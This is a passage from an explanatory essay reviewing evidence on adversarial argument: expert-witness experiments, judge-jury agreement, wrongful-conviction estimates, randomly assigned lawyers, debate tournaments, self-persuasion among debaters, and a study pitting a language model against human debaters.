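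Albertazzi and colleagues also found that people struggle when experts disagree and cannot explain themselves. In their experiment, senders reported a number, and a decision-maker had to work out whether the true number was positive or negative. Adding a second sender did not improve decisions. Decision-makers followed the two reports about 98% of the time when both pointed the same way, but their choices split 51% to 49% when the reports conflicted.

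Other experiments that Albertazzi and colleagues review fit the theory reasonably well. In a 2021 study by Sheth, senders could withhold information but not lie, and competition made them disclose more, though not everything. In a 2015 study by Lai and co-workers, two experts conveyed more information than one did when the question had several parts, as Battaglini's model predicts. In two 2019 studies where the question had only one part, a second expert did not improve decisions.

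### Weaker students and harder problems

An exchange of reasons is most valuable to judges who could not have found the answer themselves. Boudreau and McCubbins (2009), in *Competition in the Courtroom*, used the same experiments to compare students with higher and lower SAT mathematics scores, and easy problems with hard ones. Between 54% and 90% of the control group solved each easy problem, and between 6% and 46% solved each hard one. The table shows estimated earnings in cents per problem. (One estimate exceeds the 50 cents a student could actually earn because it comes from a statistical model.)

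| Condition | Weaker students | Stronger students | Easy problems | Hard problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working alone | 9 | 16 | 29 | 2 |
| Two experts | 7 | 19 | 25 | 13 |
| Reasons, free | 27 | 34 | 45 | 12 |
| Reasons, $1 each | 24 | 35 | 41 | 12 |
| $1 penalty | 28 | 32 | 44 | 36 |
| $15 penalty | 35 | 36 | 53 | 40 |
| Verification half the time | 32 | 29 | 50 | −9 |

Two competing experts did not help weaker students when they gave no reasons, but did when they exchanged reasons. Boudreau and McCubbins conclude that exchanging reasons closed the gap between weaker and stronger students, which overstates the result. When each reason cost the expert $1, the gap was 11 cents, almost the same as the 12-cent gap when experts competed without giving reasons. The researchers count the 11-cent gap as closed only because it was not statistically significant. "Weaker" is also relative, since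 this group included students who had scored better than 86% of test-takers nationally.

Experts' reasons did not help students on the hard problems, where students earned 12 cents with them and 13 cents without. Boudreau and McCubbins suggest that the explanations were too difficult for most students to follow, or that the exchange turned into the experts accusing each other of lying. In either case, one of the conditions for demonstrability was missing, because the helpful expert knew the right answer but the students could not recognise the proof or did not receive one.

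Penalties kept working on hard problems because both experts usually gave the same answer, which students could copy without understanding the problem. But the researchers knew every right answer and so could punish every lie, which a court that needs a jury cannot do. Weaker enforcement was less dependable. When the researchers corrected lies half the time and imposed no penalty, students lost an average of 9 cents on hard problems, a worse result than that of students working alone.

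Boudreau and McCubbins argue from these results that reformers should strengthen adversarial procedure instead of replacing it. Their experiments show that some of its features can help people who would otherwise have no advice. But they did not test how students did after hearing from a single neutral expert, the comparison a reformer would want.

### Whether an opponent exposes bad science

Expert evidence in court often depends on whether somebody ran a study properly. An opposing expert might help jurors spot a flawed study, or might only make them trust all experts less. Suppose mock jurors accept conclusions from a sound study 70% of the time and from a flawed study 50% of the time. If the opposing expert's testimony lowers both figures by 20 points, jurors have become more sceptical but no better at telling the studies apart. If it lowers only the figure for the flawed study, they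 have become more *sensitive* to quality.

Lora Levett and Margaret Bull Kovera (2008) ran this kind of test with members of the public, who read a case summary in which the defence expert's research was either good or poor. Some also read testimony from an opposing expert. According to Hans (2025), in *Juries Judging Science*, the opposing expert made mock jurors more sceptical even when the research was good, and did not help them notice the flaws in the poor research. The mock jurors did distinguish between good and poor research, but no better after reading the opposing expert's testimony.

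An earlier experiment by Kovera and co-workers (1999), in which undergraduates judged a hostile workplace case, also found that cross-examination did not make them more sensitive to the quality of the expert's research. One reason may be that people need some knowledge of research methods to appreciate the criticism. Hans cites a US survey in which 60% of adults could identify the value of a control group. The rest may not distinguish a lawyer's point that a study lacked a control group from a routine attack on a witness.

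Later studies with forensic evidence found that opposing experts can have large effects. Gregory Mitchell and Brandon Garrett (2021) had a defence expert answer a prosecution expert who linked the defendant to a fingerprint. The prosecution evidence lost its effect when the defence expert said that the print was too poor to judge or that it excluded the defendant. Testimony about the method's error rates was less effective. In a 2024 study by Garrett and others, however, a defence expert who explained the limits of firearms examination reduced the influence of the prosecution's examiner.

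Hans contrasts the fingerprint study with Levett and Kovera's, but the two measured different things. Showing that a rebuttal weakens the prosecution's evidence does not show that jurors can tell a justified rebuttal from an unjustified one. To test that, researchers would have to vary whether the original evidence was sound, as Levett and Kovera did. If the same rebuttal discredits a competent fingerprint examiner as much as a mistaken one, it helps any defendant who can pay for it, whether or not the fingerprint evidence is sound.

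Two opposed arguments can also both be wrong. Hans describes two common errors about DNA evidence. Suppose 1% of people would match a sample from a crime scene, and the defendant matches. A prosecutor might say that the chance of guilt is 99%, while a defence lawyer might say that the match is worthless because so many other people would match. The right conclusion depends on the other evidence. If it narrows the possible sources to the defendant and nine other people, all equally likely before the test, the chance that the sample came from the defendant is about 92%. If it narrows them only to the residents of a large city, the chance is well below 1%. A juror who compromises between the two lawyers has no particular reason to end up near either figure.

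### One expert for each side

The students in Boudreau and McCubbins's experiments learned most when two experts agreed. Jurors rarely hear experts agree, because each side picks one who supports it. Vanderbilt University's *Conflicting expert witnesses can give inaccurate view of science* describes what the law professor Rebecca Haw calls the "99-1 problem". If 99 of 100 experts would testify that the earth is round and one that it is flat, a court that hears one from each side will see an apparently even split.

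Haw points out that courts do not hear from a random sample of experts. If 99 of 100 experts say that the earth is round, two picked at random would both say so 98% of the time. Letting each side choose its own witnesses hides this agreement, which even jurors who understand none of the science could use as a clue.

As one remedy, Haw proposes allowing or requiring testimony about how far scientists agree, perhaps based on systematic surveys of expert opinion. Haw also proposes letting each side strike some of the other's experts, as lawyers can already do with potential jurors. A side with 99 experts to choose from would call another, while a side with only one might lose its case or never bring it. Courts would sometimes exclude a lone expert who was right. Haw accepts this because courts need some basis for their decisions, and scientific consensus, though sometimes wrong, is the best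 guide available.

The same concern applies to experts who do not intend to mislead. UVA Health's *Bias in the courtroom* describes an experiment with forensic psychologists and psychiatrists, whose professional ethics require them to be impartial. Those who believed they were working for the prosecution tended to rate sexually violent offenders as more likely to reoffend than did those who believed they were working for the defence. A penalty for lying would not correct this, because an expert can sincerely believe a biased rating.

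### What laboratory trials leave out

Boudreau and McCubbins's experts knew the right answer for certain, so any false statement was a lie. In many trials, nobody in the courtroom knows the answer. A medical expert may be wrong about what caused a patient's illness, with neither side able to find out. In that case, no participant in the exchange of reasons is guaranteed to be honest.

Listening is also easy in the laboratory. Students in these experiments read a short transcript and then answered one question, while a real juror may have to follow technical evidence for weeks. In a related experiment that Boudreau and McCubbins cite, 97% of participants chose to receive information from others when it was free, 50% when it cost a little, and 4% when it cost more. In another version, participants who had to pay to exchange reasons answered fewer problems correctly than people who could not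 communicate. Listening takes jurors effort rather than money, and they can stop without anyone noticing.

Most of these studies end before jurors deliberate. Students reading the experts' reasons answered alone, so a student who understood the proof could not explain it to one who did not. Hans and co-workers had jurors deliberate in a mock trial about DNA from hairs found in a suspect's sweatshirt, and tested their understanding of the science before and after. Jurors with less formal education understood less at the start and gained the most from the discussion.

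## What court records show about lawyers, juries and errors

In a real trial, jurors deliberate and their verdict has consequences, but court records don't show who was truly guilty or liable. Diamond (2003), in *Truth, Justice, and the Jury*, gives the example of a car accident in which the plaintiff says the light was red and the defendant says it was green. If there are no other witnesses, the verdict depends on whom the jury believes. Both drivers may be sincere, and nobody can check afterward what color the light was.

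Spencer (2006), in *Estimating the Accuracy of Jury Verdicts*, points out that a verdict can be "correct" because it applies the law properly or because it matches what happened. A jury that acquits a guilty man because the prosecution proved too little is correct only in the first sense. Researchers therefore use stand-ins for the truth, and the best-known is a second opinion on the same case.

### A second opinion from the trial judge

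In the 1950s, Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel asked 555 American trial judges how they would have decided their jury cases. Their book *The American Jury* (1966) covers 3,576 criminal trials. *Judge-Jury Agreement in Criminal Cases* (Eisenberg, Hannaford-Agor and colleagues, 2005) repeated the comparison with 318 trials from Los Angeles, Phoenix, the Bronx and Washington, DC. The table counts each hung jury as half a conviction and half an acquittal.

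| | 1954–58 | 2000–01 |
|---|---|---|
| Both convict | 64% | 62% |
| Both acquit | 14% | 13% |
| Only the trial judge would convict | 19% | 19% |
| Only the jury would convict | 3% | 6% |

Trial judges and juries agreed in 78% of the earlier cases and 75% of the later ones. Some of that agreement would be expected by chance, because both convict most defendants. Spencer calculates that if they had convicted as often as they did but ignored the facts of each case, they would still have agreed 62% of the time.

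The agreement beyond that level shows that something about each case influenced both the judge and the jury, but as Diamond says, it does not show which was closer to the truth. Both hear the same lawyers. Kalven and Zeisel thought that unequal lawyers explained only a few of the disagreements, but the disagreements do not include cases in which a lawyer persuaded both the judge and the jury.

When judge and jury disagreed, the jury was usually more lenient. Farrell and Givelber (2010) write in *Liberation Reconsidered* that Kalven and Zeisel believed close evidence "liberated" jurors to follow values outside the law. Eisenberg and colleagues found that juries wanted stronger evidence to convict than judges did. Among cases that trial judges rated as medium in strength, only the judge would have convicted in 35, and only the jury convicted in 10. Many of these disagreements may have been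 about how much proof is enough rather than what the defendant did.

### What 80% agreement implies

Excluding hung juries, the trial judges and juries in Kalven and Zeisel's study agreed in about 80 cases out of 100. In each of the other 20, either the judge or the jury must have been wrong, so they made at least 20 mistakes between them. If they were equally accurate, each was right at most 90% of the time. The agreement rate doesn't set a useful lower limit on their accuracy, because both could have been wrong in any number of the 80 cases where they agreed.

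Spencer uses this reasoning to estimate accuracy, assuming that the trial judge and the jury have the same chance *p* of being right and make their mistakes independently. They then agree with probability *p*² + (1 − *p*)², which equals 80% when *p* is about 89%. It also equals 80% when *p* is about 11%, which only outside knowledge can rule out. The newer study's agreement rate of 77% gives an accuracy of 87%.

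The 87% estimate assumes that judge and jury err independently, which is doubtful because both hear the same witnesses. Suppose they agree in 80 of 100 cases, but a convincing, mistaken witness has misled them both in 15 of those 80. If each is right in half of the 20 disagreements, each is right in only 75 of the 100 cases. Spencer therefore thinks 87% is more likely to be too high than too low.

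Spencer also estimated wrongful convictions and wrongful acquittals separately, using trial judges' and jurors' ratings of the evidence in the newer study. By one model, juries convicted 25% of the defendants who were not guilty and acquitted 14% of those who were. That would mean about 10% of convicted defendants were not guilty, with a standard error of 3 percentage points. But the model assumes that shared mistakes disappear once the evidence ratings are taken into account, which Spencer calls an oversimplification. It may also count guilty defendants as innocent if the case against them was weak. The four places were not a random sample of American courts, so the figure does not apply to the whole country.

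### Convictions that courts later overturn

Exonerations are firmer evidence about individual cases, but they reveal only the errors that somebody finds. US Supreme Court justice Antonin Scalia put the error rate of American criminal convictions at 0.027%, a figure found by dividing known exonerations by all felony convictions. Gross, O'Brien and colleagues (2014), in *Rate of false conviction of criminal defendants who are sentenced to death*, call this claim "silly". Nearly all the known exonerations came from a small subset of murder and rape cases, while the total number of convictions included burglaries and drug offences that hardly anyone re-examines.

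Lawyers and courts review death sentences more often than other sentences. Death sentences make up less than 0.1% of prison sentences but accounted for about 12% of known exonerations between 1989 and early 2012. Gross and colleagues reasoned that if reviewers find most of the innocent people on death row, the exoneration rate there should approach the rate of false convictions.

American courts sentenced 7,482 people to death from 1973 to 2004, and 117 of them (1.6%) were exonerated in proceedings that began by the end of 2004. That percentage understates how many were innocent, partly because some had been on death row for only a year or two by then, and many others had been moved from death row to life imprisonment, where the rate of exoneration was about one-eighth as high.

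To correct for this, Gross and colleagues used survival analysis, a method that medical researchers use when patients leave a study early. Suppose that courts exonerate 20 of 1,000 people on death row (2%) over a decade, then move 490 others to life imprisonment. In the second decade, they exonerate 10 of the remaining 490, again about 2%. A simple count gives 30 exonerations out of 1,000, or 3%. Survival analysis estimates the share who would have been exonerated if everyone had stayed on death row, which is about 4%.

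With the real data, an estimated 4.1% of people sentenced to death would be exonerated if they all remained under threat of execution for 21.4 years (95% confidence interval 2.8% to 5.2%).

The 4.1% estimate assumes that people who left death row were as likely to be innocent as those who stayed, but Gross and colleagues doubt this. They expect fewer innocent people among those executed and more among those resentenced to life imprisonment, since courts often reduce a sentence when they doubt guilt. If the executed had no chance of exoneration and the resentenced had twice the average chance, the estimate would be 4.4%. If the resentenced had only the average chance, the same formula would give about 3.3%. The claim that 4.1% is conservative therefore depends partly on a judgement about why courts reduce sentences.

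The estimate also depends on exonerated people being innocent. If 10% of them were guilty, it would fall to 3.7%. It could also be too low, because the calculation treats all 216 people still on death row after 21.4 years as guilty, and some of them are probably innocent.

Gross and colleagues warn against applying the figure to other crimes. The figure also leaves out guilty people whom juries acquitted, and it doesn't show why the verdicts were wrong. A jury may convict an innocent person because a witness lied, the police missed something, or the prosecutor outargued the defence.

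### Lawyers assigned by chance

Lawyers with strong reputations can usually choose strong cases. In a few places, however, courts or public defenders' offices assign lawyers without regard to the case.

Since April 1993, Philadelphia has assigned every fifth murder defendant who cannot afford a lawyer to its public defenders, and the rest to private lawyers appointed by trial judges. Anderson and Heaton (2012), in *How Much Difference Does the Lawyer Make?*, compared 3,157 of these defendants from 1994 to 2005.

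Of the defendants assigned appointed lawyers, 26.2% received life sentences, compared with 19.5% of those assigned public defenders. This 6.7-point difference understates the effect of having a public defender, because many defendants changed lawyers. At a later hearing, only 59% of those assigned a public defender had one, compared with 15.5% of those assigned an appointed lawyer. The assignment therefore changed the type of lawyer for only about 44% of defendants, and dividing 6.7 by 0.44 gives an effect of about 15 points. After adjusting for defendants' records and charges, Anderson and Heaton estimated that public defenders reduced the chance of a life sentence by 16 points, or 62%.

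They also report that public defenders reduced murder convictions by 19%, but the evidence is weaker. Without the adjustments, the reduction was about 5 percentage points and could be due to chance. With them, it was 11 points but would not remain statistically significant after a correction for the number of outcomes tested.

The type of lawyer made no clear difference to whether a defendant was convicted of at least one charge, as about 80% of both groups were. But public defenders' clients were 21 percentage points more likely to plead guilty, and Anderson and Heaton suggest that many avoided a murder conviction by admitting a lesser charge. Much of the effect may therefore come from persuading clients and prosecutors rather than juries.

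In *The Luck of the Draw*, Abrams and Yoon (2007) studied 11,866 felony cases that the public defender's office in Las Vegas had assigned at random among 76 lawyers. Overall, 39% of clients were locked up. Clients of a lawyer at the 90th percentile of ability were 14 percentage points less likely to be locked up than clients of a lawyer at the 10th. Clients of lawyers with ten years' experience served 17% less time on average than clients of lawyers in their first year.

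Luck makes lawyers look more unequal than they are. If the 76 lawyers had been equally good and had shared the cases evenly, chance alone would have produced a gap of about 10 points between the 90th and 10th percentiles. Abrams and Yoon's statistical test showed that chance could not explain all the differences between lawyers, but the size of the real differences is less certain. Their article also gives two figures for the corresponding difference in sentence length, 1.2 months in the introduction and 5.8 months in the results.

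In *Make or Buy?*, Shem-Tov found similar effects in San Francisco by comparing defendants who faced trial together but had different types of lawyer. Public defenders reduced the chance of a prison sentence by 22% and the length of prison sentences by 10%.

### Justice Blackmun's grades

Few of the Las Vegas cases reached trial, so they provide little evidence about courtroom argument. Harry Blackmun, a US Supreme Court justice from 1970 to 1994, kept private notes in which he graded the lawyers who argued before him. *The Influence of Oral Arguments on the U.S. Supreme Court* (Johnson, Wahlbeck and Spriggs, 2006) used these grades to test whether better oral arguments won more votes.

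The researchers report that a justice's chance of voting for a side "increases dramatically" if its lawyer argued better than the opposing lawyer, according to the part of their abstract that Washington Monthly reprints. They also found that Blackmun's politics did not fully explain the grades he gave lawyers. SCOTUSblog's *The Influence of Oral Arguments* describes a later paper in which they applied the grades to a random sample of 539 cases.

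But nobody assigned these lawyers at random, and a lawyer with the law on her side may find it easier to argue well. The Monkey Cage's *More on the Persuasiveness of Oral Arguments* (2012) quotes a footnote in which the researchers concede this possibility but reply that the Court mostly takes difficult cases, in which neither side clearly has the better position.

That answers only part of the objection. A difficult case can still favour one side somewhat, and a small advantage that all nine justices notice could affect both Blackmun's grade and his colleagues' votes. Blackmun may also have given higher marks to arguments he already agreed with, as people do in experiments on belief bias. The grades are good evidence that strong performances and wins go together, but much weaker evidence that the performances caused the wins.

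### Whether good lawyers mislead courts or inform them

Even when lawyers were assigned at random, a difference in outcomes could have two explanations. A skilled lawyer might win an acquittal by making a truthful witness look unreliable, like the better advocate with the worse case in the earlier skill-gap calculation. Or she might find a witness whom a less careful lawyer would never have looked for.

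An invented example shows why conviction rates cannot separate the two. Suppose 100 defendants go to trial, 80 of them guilty and 20 innocent.

| Defence lawyers | Guilty people convicted | Innocent people convicted | All convictions | Wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 72 | 8 | 80 | 16 |
| Strong, and bring out facts | 70 | 0 | 70 | 10 |
| Strong, and mislead | 62 | 8 | 70 | 26 |

Both kinds of strong lawyer reduce convictions from 80 to 70, but one kind prevents six wrong verdicts and the other adds ten. Of these figures, court records contain only total convictions, so they can't be used to distinguish the two kinds.

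Anderson and Heaton's interviews with 20 lawyers and judges in Philadelphia suggest that better preparation explains much of the difference there. Public defenders worked in pairs, with investigators and their own budget for expert witnesses. Appointed lawyers had to ask a trial judge for that money. They received a flat fee for preparation, $1,333 if the case ended before trial and $2,000 if it went to trial. Lawyers who are paid nothing extra to investigate are likely to miss facts, so some of the public defenders' advantage probably came from giving the court more facts.

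Preparation can also help a guilty client. Public defenders also spent more time winning their clients' trust, which made it easier to persuade them to accept a plea bargain. A shorter sentence does not show that the lesser charge was the right one, which is often a matter of judgment.

*Attorney Value-Added and Racial Disparities in the Criminal Justice System* (Mikdash, Hoekstra and Oh, 2026) examined 20,895 misdemeanour charges in the Texas county that includes Austin, where a rota assigns lawyers almost at random. Having a lawyer at the 90th percentile rather than the 10th raised the chance of dismissal by 6 percentage points. Better lawyers tended to be less experienced, whereas in Las Vegas they tended to be more experienced.

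Mikdash and colleagues also looked at why better lawyers helped Black defendants about twice as much as white ones. The results are consistent with differences in lawyers' skill before trial, such as in dealing with prosecutors, and came mainly from legally ambiguous cases. Courtroom eloquence is therefore an unlikely explanation, but better lawyers could still have succeeded either by informing or by misleading, since both new facts and misleading arguments are more likely to change the outcome of an ambiguous case. The study measures dismissals and jail sentences, but not whether those outcomes were correct.

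To tell the two readings apart, researchers would need lawyers assigned at random and a later test of guilt, such as DNA analysis of stored evidence from every case, including acquittals. If good lawyers mainly inform juries, the extra acquittals they win should go to defendants whom the test clears. If they mainly mislead juries, about as many should go to defendants whom the test implicates.

Such a study would have to be very large. About 260 of the 480 Philadelphia defendants assigned to public defenders were convicted of murder. Even at the error rate that Gross and colleagues estimate for death sentences, only about 11 of those 260 would be innocent. DNA tests would settle few of those cases because they are useful mainly in rape investigations. Only 18 of 142 death-row exonerations since 1973 resulted from DNA tests after conviction.

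A more practical experiment would randomly give some defence lawyers extra money for investigators and others extra training in courtroom argument. If only the money for investigators changed outcomes, the likely reason would be new facts. Lawyers would still present only a selection of those facts to the court, as the partisan law students did in Lind and colleagues' study.

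## Competitive debate tournaments and audience votes

Debaters at a student tournament argue from what they already know, for a randomly assigned side, without the investigators or expert witnesses that a well-funded defence lawyer can hire. Tournaments therefore come close to measuring skill in argument alone, and their organisers try to keep the merits of the question from determining who wins.

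### How a tournament debate works

The World Universities Debating Championship (WUDC) uses British Parliamentary debating, in which two teams of two speakers propose a statement, called the *motion*, and two other teams oppose it. The 2026 motions, listed in WUDC's *Motions*, included one that Bulgaria should adopt a progressive tax system. In the final, the proposing teams had to argue against developing AI systems that optimise for human influence.

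Four teams of two learn the motion and their sides 15 minutes before the debate. Partners may confer only with each other, and they cannot look anything up except the meaning of a word. Each speaker then has seven minutes, and opponents may interrupt with brief questions or comments. Afterwards, a panel of adjudicators tries to agree on a ranking of the teams and votes if it cannot.

The World Universities Debating Championship (WUDC) first collected its judging rules in the *Debating and Judging Manual* (2015), which its organisers overhauled in 2021 and have amended since. Under the first edition, the most persuasive team wins, but adjudicators must judge persuasiveness as an imaginary "ordinary intelligent voter" would, rather than by what persuades them personally. This voter follows the news, has no specialist knowledge and no opinion on the motion, and does not fall for fallacies. A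 powerful delivery earns nothing unless it conveys a reason. Judges at the World Schools Debating Championships must also decide as this voter, according to its guidance.

In a tournament, "persuasive" means something closer to "well argued" than it does in experiments that measure changes of opinion. WUDC concedes that its hypothetical voter is unlike most, and perhaps all, real people.

### False claims that nobody challenges

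WUDC adjudicators may rely on common knowledge, such as the fact that Russia is a major oil producer, but not on specialist knowledge. If a speaker misquotes an obscure opinion poll and no opponent challenges the claim, an adjudicator who knows the real figure must set that knowledge aside. WUDC tells adjudicators that even seriously implausible arguments "cannot be disregarded by the judge if they haven't been rebutted", although such arguments may carry little weight.

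To keep results fair, adjudicators are not supposed to correct speakers from personal knowledge. If they did, a team's result would depend on who happened to be on its panel. Muhammadin, in *Parliamentary Debating*, gives a similar explanation of why adjudicators should not declare facts true or false on their own authority.

The judge in Lipman and Seppi's model follows much the same rule and reaches the truth, but only because someone present always has both the evidence against a false claim and a reason to use it. Debaters want to rebut false claims, but after preparing for 15 minutes without access to sources, they often lack the evidence. A false statistic about an unfamiliar country may go unchallenged because nobody in the room knows it is false.

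Other competitions put more responsibility on speakers. In the United States, the National Speech & Debate Association holds debaters responsible for the validity of all the evidence they introduce, including facts and statistics they attribute to a source. This rule discourages debaters from making up evidence, but they can still present only the accurate facts that support their side.

### Why a win says little about the motion

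Teams debate the same motion in many rooms at the same time. Proposing teams win in some rooms and opposing teams in others, yet the motion cannot be both right and wrong. Even one room's result is not a clear verdict on the motion, because the four teams compete separately, so one proposing team can come first while the other comes last.

Organisers also choose motions that each side has an equal chance of winning. WUDC advises them to consider whether one side's best arguments are harder to answer, and to check this for different levels of skill, since a motion can be balanced for novices but lopsided for experts. If the correct side usually won, the motion would be a bad choice, so organisers are trying to keep the truth advantage, a term used for experiments with known answers, at zero.

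In one 2026 round, teams debated whether the developing world will become more democratic over the next decade. By 2036 that question will have an answer, provided people agree on how to measure democracy. But if the motion was well balanced, the proposing side should have won in about half the rooms, whatever the answer turns out to be.

The results do reflect skill at arguing. Teams argue different sides of different motions over about nine preliminary rounds, so a team that keeps finishing first probably isn't just lucky with its sides. Adjudicators can still disagree about a single debate, as the annotators in de Wynter and Yuan's study did. WUDC warns panels against assuming that a ranking is right because everyone reached it independently, and against picking a winner first and looking for reasons afterwards.

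### Debaters who persuade themselves

Assigning sides at random also makes tournaments a good place to study how arguing affects the arguer. Outside tournaments, people usually defend what they already believe, so a strong belief in their own case could be the cause or the result of arguing for it. A debater who is assigned a side at random isn't arguing for it because she already believed it.

Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2022), in *Self-Persuasion*, studied 473 debaters from 58 countries at four tournaments in Munich, Rotterdam, Amsterdam and London. The last two took place online because of the pandemic. Across 19 motions, the debaters filled in surveys at the start of the tournament, after preparing for each debate but before speaking, and again after each debate but before hearing who had won.

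The surveys measured three things:

- **Factual beliefs.** Debaters gave the probability that a statement was true when its truth would help one side. For a motion regretting free movement in the EU, one statement was that more than 35% of British respondents to a 2018 survey saw more disadvantages than advantages for their country in the Schengen Area, Europe's zone of passport-free travel.
- **Confidence in the side.** Debaters gave the probability that proposing teams would win at least half of the other debates on the same motion. Leaving out their own debate meant that they were rating the case and not their own ability.
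- **Donations.** Debaters divided up to €10 between a neutral charity and one whose cause was connected with the motion, choosing among nine possible splits.

The researchers paid for accuracy on the first two measures, using lottery tickets whose value depended on how close each answer was to the truth. Suppose a debater thinks a statement is 70% likely to be true. She does best by reporting that belief, which gives her a 79% chance of winning the prize. If she exaggerates and says 90%, her chance falls to 75%.

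At the start of the tournament, debaters who would later argue for a motion had the same factual beliefs as those who would argue against it. After 15 minutes of preparation, their beliefs differed. The table shows how much more the proposing debaters favoured the proposition than the opposing debaters did. The confidence figures come only from the online tournaments, where the researchers asked about confidence both times.

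| | Before speaking | After the debate |
|---|---|---|
| Factual beliefs | 7.2 points | 5.1 points |
| Confidence in the side | 6.9 points | 7.9 points |
| Donations | 0.1 steps | 0.2 steps |

Two debaters who would both have given a statement a 50% chance of being true would typically end up at about 46% and 54%. Across all four tournaments, the gap before speaking was 0.26 standard deviations for factual beliefs and 0.23 for confidence. The gap in donations was only 0.05 standard deviations and could have been due to chance, though it became statistically reliable after the debate.

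#### What an hour of argument changed

None of the changes between the two columns was statistically reliable, even though debaters on both sides heard the same speeches, which might be expected to bring their beliefs closer together. The study had about a 79% chance of detecting a halving of the gap in factual beliefs, so a large correction is unlikely, but the study could have missed a modest one.

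In the online tournaments, the number of arguments debaters could list for the other side rose from 2.8 to 3.5. They had learned more of the opposing case but had not reliably moved towards it.

Political disagreement may have fallen more. People whose politics suited the proposition favoured it in their factual beliefs by 4.6 points before the debates and 1.4 points afterwards. Schwardmann and colleagues suggest this happened because many people argued against their own politics, whereas the debate kept reinforcing the side they had drawn. Both estimates are imprecise, so chance could explain much of the fall.

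In the online tournaments, the researchers asked about the facts again on the second day. About 80% of the gap measured after the debates remained, even though the debaters had since debated at least one unrelated motion.

#### Money, experience and neutrality

Some online questions carried a prize of €5 and others €50. The gap in factual beliefs was 7.5 points with the small prize and 8.1 with the large one. The gap in confidence was 9.0 points with the small prize and 5.0 with the large one, but that difference could be due to chance. Higher stakes did not clearly reduce bias, though they might have reduced it for confidence.

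Debaters with more years of experience than the median had a gap of about 4 points in their factual beliefs, compared with 10 points for the rest. But they were just as biased as newer debaters in their confidence in the side they had drawn.

The adjudicators at the online tournaments answered the same factual questions without having a side to defend. Their answers would have won the prize about 69% of the time, compared with 65% to 66% for debaters. Both groups did worse than somebody who answered "50%" to every question, who would have won 75% of the time under the scoring rule. Having no side to defend may have made the adjudicators more accurate, but they still overestimated how much they knew about these facts.

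Adjudicators also expected the bias. They predicted a 10.5-point gap in factual beliefs, and the actual gap in those tournaments was 7.8 points. Their prediction for the gap in confidence was within a point of the actual figure. Many adjudicators are experienced debaters, so the bias evidently persists in a community whose members know about it.

#### Smaller than in the laboratory

Linda Babcock and co-workers had already found self-persuasion in a 1995 laboratory experiment in which pairs negotiated a settlement in a fictitious lawsuit. Pairs who learned their sides before reading the evidence disagreed more about what was fair than pairs who learned their sides afterwards. A later replication found an effect about half as large.

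Schwardmann and colleagues compared their results with seven such studies, whose effects averaged 0.87 standard deviations. Their own three measures averaged 0.18, about 21% as large. Without donations, which barely changed, the average for beliefs and confidence was about 28% of the laboratory effect.

Researchers may have chosen laboratory topics that left much room for bias, and journals may have preferred studies with large effects. The topic did matter in the tournaments. On a motion about hiring private military companies to fight terrorism, the effect on factual beliefs was more than three times the average, while on several other motions it was close to zero.

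#### Belief as an advantage

After preparing, debaters listed almost one more argument for their own side than for the other. Mercier and Sperber would expect this one-sided search from people preparing to argue. The researchers estimated that it accounted for 14% of the effect on factual beliefs and 44% of the effect on confidence.

Self-persuasion may also help people win. Debaters whose factual beliefs suited their side received slightly higher scores from adjudicators. This held for beliefs recorded at the start of the tournament, before anyone knew the motion, so it was not just a result of having prepared well. The effect was significant only at p < 0.10, short of the usual standard, which makes this the weakest of the study's findings.

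If preparing a case can lead advocates to believe it, a judge has less reason to trust an advocate who seems sincere. The human advisers in Jones and colleagues' experiments struggled to convince people of falsehoods they did not believe themselves, but an advocate who has had time to prepare may have come to believe some of what she is paid to argue. Her belief would be sincere, but she could have come to believe the opposite if she had been randomly assigned the other side.

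### Letting the audience decide

Public debates often let the audience decide the winner. In the format usually called Oxford-style, the audience votes for or against the motion before and after the speeches, and the side whose share of the vote has grown more wins. This method is meant to reward persuasion, since a final vote alone would favor the side that was more popular to begin with, but it creates other problems.

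The first comes from the starting shares. Suppose 70 people in an audience of 100 support the motion and 30 oppose it, and each side wins over 10% of the people who began on the other side. Supporters gain 3 people and lose 7, so the final vote is 66 to 34. The opponents win the debate, although they were no more persuasive than the supporters and nearly two-thirds of the audience still disagrees with them. To draw, the supporters would have to win over 7 of the 30 people against them, or 23%.

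If the original 70 were right, the wrong side won under this method. That is more likely with a well-informed audience, because the correct side starts with more supporters to lose and fewer people to convert.

A second weakness is that people can misreport their views in the first vote. Suppose an audience of 200 is evenly split and nobody changes their mind. If ten supporters vote against the motion before the debate and for it afterwards, recorded support rises from 45% to 50%, and their side wins without persuading anyone. This can also happen without any dishonesty, because someone who leans towards one side may call herself undecided at first to seem open-minded, then vote for that side after the debate.

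Organisers could account for each side's starting share of the vote by linking each person's votes before and after the debate, then comparing the proportion of listeners each side won over among those who did not already support it. This would not reveal who had misstated their first vote, and it would still measure persuasion rather than truth.

#### An AI model against experienced debaters

In *This House Debates AI*, Belluzzo, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) had Llama 3.1 405B, a language model Meta released in 2024, take part in 100 six-turn Oxford-style debates against 20 experienced human debaters. Five raters read each debate without knowing who the debaters were, chose a winner, and scored both sides from 0 to 100 on 11 qualities.

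The model won 51.2% of the time and ranked sixth of the 21 debaters by average score. If that percentage is based on the 500 individual judgments, the margin of error is at least four points either way, so the result is consistent with an even contest.

Raters generally scored the model higher than the humans on presentation, including clarity, confidence and formality. They scored the two about equally on most qualities of substance, such as evidence, originality and how convincing the case was. The better presentation evidently did not bring many extra wins, which fits WUDC's view that style should count only as far as it conveys reasons. But raters scored evidence by how good it seemed to them, so the comparison does not show that they were better at noticing false claims than the listeners who talked to a single AI persuader.

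Raters also reported their opinion of the motion before and after reading. Their opinions tended to move towards the side they picked as the winner, whether that side was the model or a human. This suggests that judging who argued better and being persuaded go together for ordinary readers, even though tournament rules separate them. It does not show which comes first, since some raters may have been persuaded by the better case and others may have picked the side they had already begun to favour.

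The result is a poor guide to current systems, since newer models have out-persuaded elite debaters in one-to-one conversations.

### Whether learning to debate improves judgment

Supporters of debate training argue that it corrects the habit of collecting arguments for only one side. A debater has to anticipate what her opponents will say, and next time she may have to argue their case herself. Experiments, including one by Charles Lord and colleagues in 1984, found that asking people to consider the opposite side can make their reasoning more balanced.

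The tournament study offers some support. Debaters came away knowing more of the other side's arguments, and experienced debaters' factual beliefs were less than half as biased as those of newer ones. But experience was not randomly assigned, and people who are good at keeping their beliefs separate from their speeches may enjoy debating more and stay with it longer. Experienced debaters also overrated the case they were assigned as much as newer ones did.

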